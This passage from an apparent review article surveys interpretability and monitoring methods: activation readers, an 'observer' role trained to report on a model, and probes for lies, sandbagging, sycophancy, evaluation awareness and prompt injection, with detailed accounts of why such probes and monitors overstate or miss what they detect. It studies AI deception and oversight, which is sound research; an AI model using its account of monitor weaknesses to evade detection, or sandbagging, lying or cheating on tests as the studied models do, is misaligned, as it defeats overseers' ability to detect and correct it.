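| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the readers helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Allowing more requests did not help Opus 4.8, and the tools also did not help when the target was Qwen3-8B.

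The predictors made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma copied the channel name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default was irrelevant. In another case, the descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised a mistaken explanation of some code and would repeat it without the surrounding context.

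Overall, the autoencoder made predictors more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. For Opus 4.8, this raised accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see. But they stated that one caused the other in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit had an effect.

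Activation readers may still be useful despite this result. Most of the behaviours were simple, and an auditor may want to know what a model believed rather than what would change its answer. But Karvonen and colleagues recommend in an accompanying blog post treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

A common defence of these tools is that they generate useful hypotheses for researchers to check. Karvonen and colleagues tested this using four case studies from the autoencoder paper, including the rabbit couplet. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the published explanation in at least 60% of attempts. Asking a language model is simpler and could have suggested these explanations, but an autoencoder may still be useful for scanning many conversations for something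 odd.

### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach gives the reader both the conversation and the activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and assistant roles. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can attend to everything the assistant computed during the conversation. Its answers stay out of the assistant's context, so questioning it does not affect the assistant's next reply.

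The observer learned to predict what the assistant would do, with answers based on five sampled responses to each prompt. It also learned to infer a trait, such as talking like a pirate, from a response written under instructions that the observer could not see. The researchers then tested whether it could detect misbehaviour, including flattery, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over five such tests.

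| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer's lead over the oracle doesn't show how much reading activations helped, because the observer also had the conversation and was trained differently. To test whether sharing the assistant's weights helped, the researchers trained two larger models on the observer's data. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But a model that read the conversation without this training scored 0.828, so the two models may have scored poorly for some reason other than not sharing the assistant's weights.

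CHIVE provides a more balanced comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's behaviour using the same data. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Privileged access might matter more for detecting lies than for predicting the effects of edits, but the evidence for it is mixed.

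The observer also has not yet been tested on a model organism trained to hide a goal. All its tests used questions with two possible answers, so the accuracy of its open-ended reports is unknown.

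## When does a probe's score overstate what it has found?

A probe's score measures how well the probe separates two groups of examples. If the groups also differ in a way the researchers did not intend, the probe can use that difference instead. Held-out examples won't reveal the problem if the researchers collected them in the same way. A control task won't reveal it either, because it uses random labels, which the unintended difference doesn't help predict. Even when a probe detects the right property, its score can mislead, since the model may not use what the probe reads, or the property may be so rare that most alarms are false.

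### Clues in the text

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to do badly on a maths test, and a probe flags the model's answers as sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The probe might be detecting the model's intention, or only the instruction to fail, which anyone could find by reading the prompt.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias before and after filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as those in the system prompt or the chain of thought. Filtering lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely filter text this way when testing monitors that read a model's output, so comparing those monitors with probes tested on unfiltered text makes the probes look better than they are.

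The researchers also trained model organisms that show the behaviour but never put it into words. On these, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. A score of 0.51 is close to chance, so the sandbagging probe may only ever have detected text. But Cooney and colleagues warned that a model trained to underperform may not represent itself as doing so, in which case the probe had nothing to find. That explanation fits the drop after filtering less well, because the model's behaviour is the same in the filtered and unfiltered tests. Probes don't always need written evidence, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe still detected the Bird Labs chatbot's denials after they removed its chain of thought.

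A probe can also score well by using individual words as clues. *The Illusion of Intent* found that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes then ranked harmless requests above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so the edit seems to have reversed a clue rather than just deleting one.

The clue that lets a probe score well may be something other than wording, such as the length of the text or its position in the conversation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in an email, file or web page for an AI agent to read. In the usual test, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the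 same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length. Without any access to the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

They then compared each attack with harmless cases from the same point in the same task. A "clean twin" has no injection, and a "look-alike" has the injection's formatting around a harmless notice. They also retrained the probe, adding twins and look-alikes to its negative examples and unformatted attacks to its positive ones. The table shows the share of each kind of case that the probes flagged, as a median over six models.

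| Case | Should the probe flag it? | Usual training | Training with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without special formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% |

The original probes had learned something about injections, since they still ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with an AUROC of 0.87. But the usual test did not distinguish them from the retrained probes, because both scored close to 1.00 on it. The improvement carried over only partly to applications outside the training data. The retrained probes still raised few false alarms there, but they flagged only 58% of unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the original probes.

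Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that these probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to make keyword matching fail. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of this advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### A direction that depends on the prompt

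To detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it, researchers often take the average activation over prompts that announce a test and subtract the average over prompts that describe ordinary use. They have to choose the wording of both sets of prompts, and the method includes no rule for choosing it.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied only this choice. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, then paired each announcement with each description around identical tasks, making 36 pairs. One announcement mentioned human supervisors watching the session. The descriptions included a private chat and an agent halfway through a job.

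The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In ten models with up to 7 billion parameters, two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine of 0.37.

One can think of each direction as a sum of three parts:

direction = shared part + part from the test wording + part from the ordinary wording

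By Noël's estimate, these account for 27.3%, 39.9% and 31.5% of the variance between them. A probe built from one template therefore consists mostly of things specific to that template, such as supervision or private conversation. Adding more tasks does not help, because a single task already gives almost the same direction as the full set. Adding wordings does. If the wordings' contributions are independent, averaging over all combinations of six test wordings and six ordinary ones would raise the shared part to about

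27.3 / (27.3 + 39.9/6 + 31.5/6) = 70%

Even the shared part might represent the topic of testing and not a belief that a test is under way.

The choice of wording also changed whether this kind of probe score rose or fell with model size, a question on which two published studies had disagreed. When Noël kept the announcement about supervisors and changed only the description of ordinary use, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models went from +0.94 to −0.82. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test examples, and both positive and negative correlations appeared again in Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

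The test examples labelled "testing" were artificial multiple-choice questions, and those labelled "deployment" were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built meaningless directions by randomly swapping the two labels within each training pair. These reached 70% to 116% of one study's published scores, which measure how far AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer. When two sets of text differ in so many ways, almost any direction separates them to some extent, and picking the best layer increases the separation. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* likewise found that such probes respond mainly to the structured format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts.

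Models may still represent being tested despite these results, and Noël doesn't claim otherwise. But a probe trained on one template needs to be tested on templates that its developers did not use. Noël estimates that comparing models would also require about nine pairs of wordings if the models differ as much as the published scores imply. With the much smaller differences that Noël measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of pairs would be enough.

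### Information that the model does not use

A probe can read the right property and still mislead us about what drives the model, as the patching experiments on rhymes showed. Tests of this kind go back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which deleted a property from a model's activations and checked whether the model got worse at its task.

They trained a linear probe to predict the property, then removed the probe's direction w from every activation h:

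h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

After this step, the probe's weighted sum is zero for every activation, so it can no longer tell them apart. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so they repeated the step until a new linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

The toy model from the first section had h = (1, 2, 5) and computed its score for "rabbit" with u = (1, −1, 0). If the probe reads only the third entry, w = (0, 0, 1), and removing that direction gives h′ = (1, 2, 0). The score for "rabbit" stays at −1, so the model was not using the property. But suppose the first entry correlates with the property and the probe has learned w = (1, 0, 1). Then h′ = (−2, 2, 2), and the score falls to −4 because the edit has damaged an entry that the model needs for something else.

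Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each deletion with removing the same number of random directions. They edited BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still identified the right word. Without any edit, it did so 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
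| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could decode where phrases begin and end from BERT's activations, yet deleting this information did not harm the model's performance. Deleting information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative than it looks, because deleting them meant removing 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries. That destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions instead was almost as harmful.

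Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have processed phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. For the results in the table, the input also included the word BERT had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting information at random lowered it only to 57.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing* (2025) later found that the original deletion procedure makes random changes to activations along with the intended one, and that two newer methods are more targeted.

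In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a finer version of the test to a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but the other 88 features most closely aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the model's choice was most sensitive.

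Next, Tiwari and colleagues deleted groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, deleting shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

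Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, although the paper's title suggests that the probe had found something irrelevant to the model. It would be a mistake to infer the model's reasons from the probe's largest weights, because a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its activity. A feature with a weight of 1 and an activity of 5 contributes 5, more than a feature with a weight of 3 that is never active. The researchers chose 16 features using both weight and activity, and deleting them flipped 17.6% of answers. Deleting the shared features did not make the model honest, since almost all the flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

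A probe can decode a concept accurately even when edits based on that concept rarely change the model's answer, and the size of this gap can differ between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) decoded the category a thing belongs to, such as cetacean for a dolphin. They then tried to change the model's answer by subtracting the direction for one category and adding the direction for another. For living things, decoding was 90% accurate in Llama-3.2-3B and 80% in Qwen3-14B. The edits succeeded 65% of the time in Llama but only 12% in Qwen.

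### Causal effects that a probe misses

The opposite error is to conclude from a probe's low score that an activation doesn't matter. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into a grid of patches, each with its own token, and gives its answer from a separate summary token.

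In one experiment, researchers took an image with shapes A and B, and another with only A. In the middle layers, they copied the activation for A from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. The model's count went from 1 to 2, even though shape A looks the same in both images, so the activation for A must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes at these layers could not reliably read the total from the tokens for individual shapes.

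In the last layers, probes decoded the count from the shape tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens no longer changed the answer, so the model was no longer using the count they contained. Probes could also decode the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but patching that token had an effect only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the model is still moving information into the summary token in the middle layers, which would overwrite an early patch.

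Part of the mismatch may arise because the probe had a harder task than the patch. The probe had to predict an exact number from one to ten, while a patch that changed the count from 1 to 2 might only have needed to signal that there was another shape. In images with three or four shapes, patches moved the count in the right direction but often failed to restore the full total. A nonlinear probe might also have done better.

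### Models that are harder to read

A probe design that works on one model may fail on another because the second model keeps less readable information. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested whether linear probes could detect when a model was predicting the next token badly. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its most likely token, already reveals much of this, so a probe is useful only if it can find bad predictions among those made with equal confidence. On average over 14 models, controlling for confidence and for the overall size of the activation removed 60% of the raw correlation between probe scores and prediction error.

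The table shows the correlation that remained in three pairs of models. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to zero, and Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too weak to count as a detection.

| Models | What they have in common | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B | Training text and most of the training procedure | 0.25 and 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | Approximate number of parameters | 0.26 and 0.09 |
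| Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Number of layers, attention heads and activation entries | 0.31 and 0.09 |

The models with low scores still scored low when another layer or a nonlinear probe was used. The signal had been present early in training, when the correlation was about 0.3 in both Pythia models. It then fell in both and recovered only in the smaller one, although the larger one ended up better at predicting text.

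The word "determines" in the title is too strong. In the Pythia family, the signal was lost only in models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. No other Pythia model has either number, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B share the same basic shape but still differ, which suggests that the difference comes from training. The study also covers only errors in predicting ordinary text, and a model whose errors a probe can't detect might still have detectable lies or goals. Still, when a probe detects nothing in a new model, that result is weak evidence that nothing is there until researchers have shown that the probe can detect known cases in that model.

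### An AUROC of 0.95 when one case in 1,000 is positive

If only one in every 1,000 statements by a model is a lie, a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still be wrong most of the times it flags one. AUROC compares a random lie with a random honest statement, so it doesn't depend on how rare lies are. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools for predicting violence, which can rank cases well even when most of their warnings are wrong.

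To raise alarms, someone has to choose a threshold. How many lies it catches depends on how the scores are distributed. A common simplification is that the scores of lies and of honest statements both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 gives d′ = 2.33. Now put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average honest statement, so that it flags 1% of honest statements. This is also the average score of a lie, so the detector catches half of the lies.

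Among 100,000 statements there are 100 lies and 99,900 honest statements. The detector flags 50 lies and 999 honest statements, and the share of alarms that are right is

50 / (50 + 999) = 4.8%

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

| Honest statements flagged | Lies caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 4,995 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
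| 0.1% | 22 | 100 | 18% |

Real detectors can do worse than normal curves with the same AUROC would suggest. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold certified to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught 64% of cases, compared with the roughly 78% that normal curves would predict. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, using a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of cases were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. If 0.1% were attacks, that share would fall to 0.4%. The study adds that these shares also depend on how many of the harmless cases resemble attacks.

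A detector like the one in the example can still be a useful first filter. At the 1% threshold, it reduces 100,000 statements to 1,049 for a slower check, and a flagged statement is 48 times as likely to be a lie as a random one. However, it misses half of the lies, so they never reach the slower check.

For a single statement, the effect of an alarm depends on what the investigator already believed:

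odds after the alarm = odds before × (share of lies flagged / share of honest statements flagged)

At the 1% threshold, the alarm multiplies the odds by 50. An investigator who thought a denial was as likely to be false as true should now be 98% sure that it is false. One who had put the chance that it was false at one in 1,000 should be only 4.8% sure. If the investigator asks the model the same thing again, a second alarm would multiply the odds by another 50 only if the detector's errors were independent. If the detector is reacting to the wording or format of the conversation, it will probably make the same mistake again.

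## Does reading or editing activations change what the model does?

Reading activations with a probe doesn't change what the model writes if the researcher computes a score from a copy of the activation and does nothing with the score. The probe can still be wrong about the model. Editing activations is meant to change the computation, but an edit may also change things the researcher didn't intend, or produce the expected result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

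### Reading a copy

Let h be the activation at one layer for one token. The next layer computes

h_next = f(h)

where f stands for everything the layer does, including its attention to earlier tokens. The probe computes a separate number:

s = g(h)

The layer does not take s as an input. It receives the same h whether or not the probe ran, so the model produces the same next-token scores. This holds whether g is a weighted sum, an MLP or an activation oracle with billions of parameters.

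The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs can differ even without a probe. With the same random seed, they should match. A programming mistake could still make them differ, for instance if the probe draws random numbers from the generator that picks the tokens.

People can also act on the probe's score s. Ashok and May used their probe's confidence to decide whether the model should write an explanation, and a company might block any reply that a probe flags. In both cases, the probe affects what users see only through a rule that somebody added. Retraining the model on the probe's scores, however, changes f itself.

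### Rounding errors

Probing can involve running the model in a different way from usual. A researcher may need software that exposes the activations, or may recompute them from a finished transcript. In exact arithmetic this would not matter, but computers round. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so the order of addition can affect the result:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 → 1.0078

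(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1

The order depends on details such as the number of processors and the batch size (how many requests the computer handles together). In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on 12 hardware and batch configurations, always taking the most probable token. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, which fell to zero with 32-bit numbers. In one example, the most probable token was "know" in one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). A difference in one token can change the rest of the answer.

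Most services that run language models can return different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, attributes this to batch sizes that vary with the load on the server. Software can make the outputs repeatable, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

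These differences come from how the computer runs the model, and they would occur without any probe. A researcher can confirm this by running the same software on the same hardware with the probe on and off. The differences matter more when someone probes a model in a laboratory and assumes that the deployed version produced its answer the same way.

### The comparison with quantum measurement

An activation is a list of numbers in a computer's memory. Software can copy it exactly, run a hundred probes on the copies in any order, and get the same hundred results each time. This differs from measurement in quantum physics, which the phrase "observer effect" may suggest. A quantum measurement generally changes the state of the thing measured, and physicists can't avoid this by measuring a copy, because no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state.

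Activations have definite values before anyone reads them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the model's computation as a deterministic causal system, in which the prompt fixes every activation. Randomness enters only when the software picks a token, and reading an activation does not affect that choice.

A passive probe adds nothing to the model's input, so the model has nothing to react to, unlike people, who may behave differently when they notice a camera.

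### Probes that ask a question

Some probes do add something to the input. Cooney and colleagues' did-you-lie probe, for example, reads the activation where the model answers a question about its previous message. Whether the question affects the behaviour under study depends on where it goes. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at token t depends only on the text up to that token:

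h_t = F(x₁, …, x_t)

A question that comes after the answer therefore cannot alter the answer's activations. (In BERT, which reads in both directions, it could.)

| Where the question goes | Activations of the answer | Later turns |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer, in a copy of the conversation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| After the answer, left in the conversation | Unchanged | Can change |
| Before the answer | Can change | Can change |

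Asking in a copy is the safest method, but the results are still hard to interpret. The probe reads new activations that the model computes in response to the question. These may draw on something the model represented while it was answering, or they may reflect a new evaluation of the conversation based only on its text. For example, a model that has written that Paris is in Germany might identify the mistake when asked about it, even if it represented nothing about falsehood while writing the sentence.

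Typing the sentence into the conversation instead of letting the model write it doesn't separate these possibilities, because under the formula the same text gives the same activations whoever wrote it. To find out what the model represented when it answered, the researcher has to probe the tokens of the answer or the ones before it.

If an edit to a model's activations stays active while the model processes a question, it can change how the model represents the question. To account for this, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, edited models' activations, asked the models whether anything had changed, and compared runs in which the edit stayed on with runs in which it was switched off before the question. Two models did no better than chance either way, but only 10 to 12 pairs of answers were usable in each condition.

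### Activations that ordinary text never produces

Patching, steering and removing a direction all replace an activation h with h + d for some change d. Replacing part of the model with an approximate copy, such as a transcoder, does the same, but d then includes the copy's errors even before the researcher edits a feature. Adding only the difference that an edit makes, as Hanna and Ameisen did, avoids most of this problem.

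Even a patch made entirely of normal values can create an abnormal activation. Suppose a model's activations have two entries and always lie within 1 of the origin. If a researcher combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside that region, about 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that this can happen for almost any shape of normal region. They also tested three common methods, including steering-style edits and sparse autoencoders, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

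The shift is harmless if later layers don't use it, as the toy model didn't use its third entry. But it can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. For example, if x never exceeds 3.5 on ordinary text, a unit that computes max(0, x − 4) always outputs 0 there. If an edit raises x to 6, the unit outputs 2, and this could produce the answer that the researcher predicted.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted units like this in four models with up to 7 billion parameters, then switched the units off to see which successful edits had depended on them. One editing method trains a direction to swap between two runs so that the output changes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of this method's successes came mainly through the planted units when those units pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Measuring how far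 an edit had moved the activation did not help identify these cases, which were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the genuine successes.

The result shows that an edit can give the right answer for the wrong reason, but it doesn't show that this happens often. In models without planted units, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring for patching and steering, but Liu and Chen's check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neurons was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which single neurons behaved abnormally.

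### Damage to other abilities

An edit can change the intended behaviour and still make the model worse at other things. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

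With an allowed loss of 1 percentage point, only 24 combinations could be steered at all, and 9 of those were still effective and within the limit on new questions. With an allowed loss of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Some failures at the stricter limit may be due to the small number of test questions rather than real damage.

The three tests did not prevent losses in abilities they didn't measure. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%.

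A language model graded longer answers for made-up content on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average score, from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08, so steering seems to have made the answers worse in general rather than controlled hallucination.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared edits based on probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens with asking for the desired content in the prompt. The edits often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked better. That is a strong argument for prompting if the aim is control. But researchers still need edits to test whether the model uses a particular representation, because a prompt can't test that.

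### Backups and counterweights

Removing an important component may have little effect because other components compensate. In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help to write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for the right name normally exceeds the score for the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. This small change does not show that the heads are unimportant.

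Eight other heads compensate for the loss. Removing them along with the original three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring how much each head's importance increases after the main heads are removed. Ranking heads by this increase distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

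Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is present all along. On their account, some components constantly push against a signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal weakens the push, which looks as though a backup has switched on. They tested 81 components in four models that judged statements true or false. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict followed a line:

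contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal and a is the contribution when λ is zero. The slope γ was negative for 52 components, which makes them counterweights. The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but the researchers had selected them for their connection to words about truth. Whichever account is right for a given component, the edit's visible effect understates the importance of what it removed.

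### How strong is the edit?

The same analysis shows that "removing" a signal can mean very different things. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Ahmad and colleagues measure an edit's strength relative to the midpoint, which is 4 here. If the edit sets the neuron to v, then

λ = (v − 4) / 2

The neuron's value on the true statement gives λ = 1, and its value on the false statement gives λ = −1. Setting the neuron to 4 gives λ = 0, which removes the difference between the statements. Setting it to zero, the most obvious way to delete it, instead gives λ = −2, which signals "false" twice as strongly as the false statement does. For a neuron with values of 1 and −1 on the two statements, setting it to zero would remove the signal exactly.

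Strength matters for steering too. Jung and colleagues steered OLMo's stories towards or away from events between characters at six strengths, each double the last. Steering worked in both directions only at the two highest strengths, so if they had stopped at the fourth, they might have concluded that OLMo could not be steered this way either.

### Random directions as a control

When adding a "truthfulness" direction to a model's activations makes the model more truthful, researchers usually check whether a random direction of equal size does the same. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. Ferrara points out that it therefore tends to disturb the model less than a meaningful direction of the same size, which makes the meaningful one look more special than it is.

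Two studies from August 2026 matched the directions by their effect on the model's output instead. In one of them, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much each edit changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. For a small edit of strength c, this disturbance is approximately

½ × c² × k

where k is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If k is 8 for the steering direction and 2 for a random one, equal strengths disturb the model four times as much in the steering direction. The random direction needs twice the strength for a fair comparison.

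Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken claims. They also tested 320 matched random directions, which produced 26.5% of the steering direction's effect on average. None had as large an effect. However, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the steering direction produced 73% of its effect. Outperforming random directions therefore shows that a steering direction matters, but not that it is the model's own representation of the concept.

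It also doesn't show that researchers have named the concept correctly. An edit against sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong without making it contradict users who are right. Luo and colleagues tested this in two models and scored the answers in two ways. In three of the four results, the edit improved performance when the user was wrong and reduced it when the user was right. The edited direction may have represented disagreement rather than truth.

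Matching random edits to targeted ones by their effect can also fail. Ferrara's random edits disturbed one Qwen model almost exactly as much as the targeted edits did (0.231 against 0.234 on the measure used), but they disturbed a Mistral model about 40% more. Researchers who use this control therefore need to check that both kinds of edit disturb the model by about the same amount.

Random edits can produce the behaviour a researcher wants. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random directions pushed some larger Qwen models from Chinese into English, though usually less effectively than the direction for language. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) let the strength of the edit vary with the context, and random directions then performed about as well as trained ones on six of eleven tasks. The learned strengths probably explain much of that performance.

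### The necessity check

Steering shows that adding a large enough multiple of a probe's direction to the activations changes the output, but not that the behaviour depends on that direction. To test for dependence, a researcher removes the direction from the activations and checks whether the behaviour disappears. This is the deletion step from amnesic probing, used here to validate a probe.

A direction can pass the detection and steering tests but fail this one. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the first entry of its activation is above zero. Harmful requests give h = (2, 2) and harmless ones give h = (−2, −2). The second entry tracks something that merely accompanies harmful requests, such as their wording. A probe with weights w = (1, 3) scores harmful requests 8 and harmless ones −8, so it separates the two perfectly.

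Steering works as well. Adding 3w to a harmless request gives (1, 7), and the model refuses. But removing w from the harmful request gives

h′ = (2, 2) − (8/10) × (1, 3) = (1.2, −0.4)

The first entry is still above zero, so the model still refuses, but the probe's score is now 0 for both kinds of request. Anyone who used the probe to check the edit would wrongly conclude that the refusal signal was gone.

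In real models, editing activations often changes behaviour only partly. For example, removing the whole direction of Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe flipped some answers but left most unchanged. When removing a direction does change behaviour, the experiment also needs Elazar and colleagues' control, which removes random directions instead, matched for their effect where possible.

### When an edit has no effect

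In the refusal example, the model does use some of what the probe detects, because its output depends entirely on the first entry and the probe's direction includes part of that entry. The edit had no effect because it removed too little of the entry. A null result may also mean that two effects cancelled, that a backup mechanism took over, that the edit was too weak, or that the model recovered the information from the original text.

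Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by trying several edit strengths, editing suspected backups at the same time, and showing that the same kind of edit works elsewhere in the same model. They can also state how large an effect they could have missed, as Jacopin did, which is much more informative than reporting only that a result was "not significant".

Ferrara calculated that the models' reports could distinguish edited runs from unedited ones with an AUROC at most 0.15 percentage points above chance. Such limits depend on choices in the analysis. Counting unreadable answers as "no change detected" instead of excluding them shifted a related estimate by 32 times its original size and reversed its sign, so the true uncertainty is larger than the stated limit suggests.

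Ma and Rui's result for Llama-3.1-70B is a more convincing null, because the patch that failed when applied at the newline usually switched the rhyme when applied at the last word of the first line. The method works in this model, so the information stored at the newline has little influence on the rhyme as long as the last word is available. If the model could not attend to the last word, it might still use the newline, as Gemma-3-27B can.

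## What happens when the measurement retrains the model?

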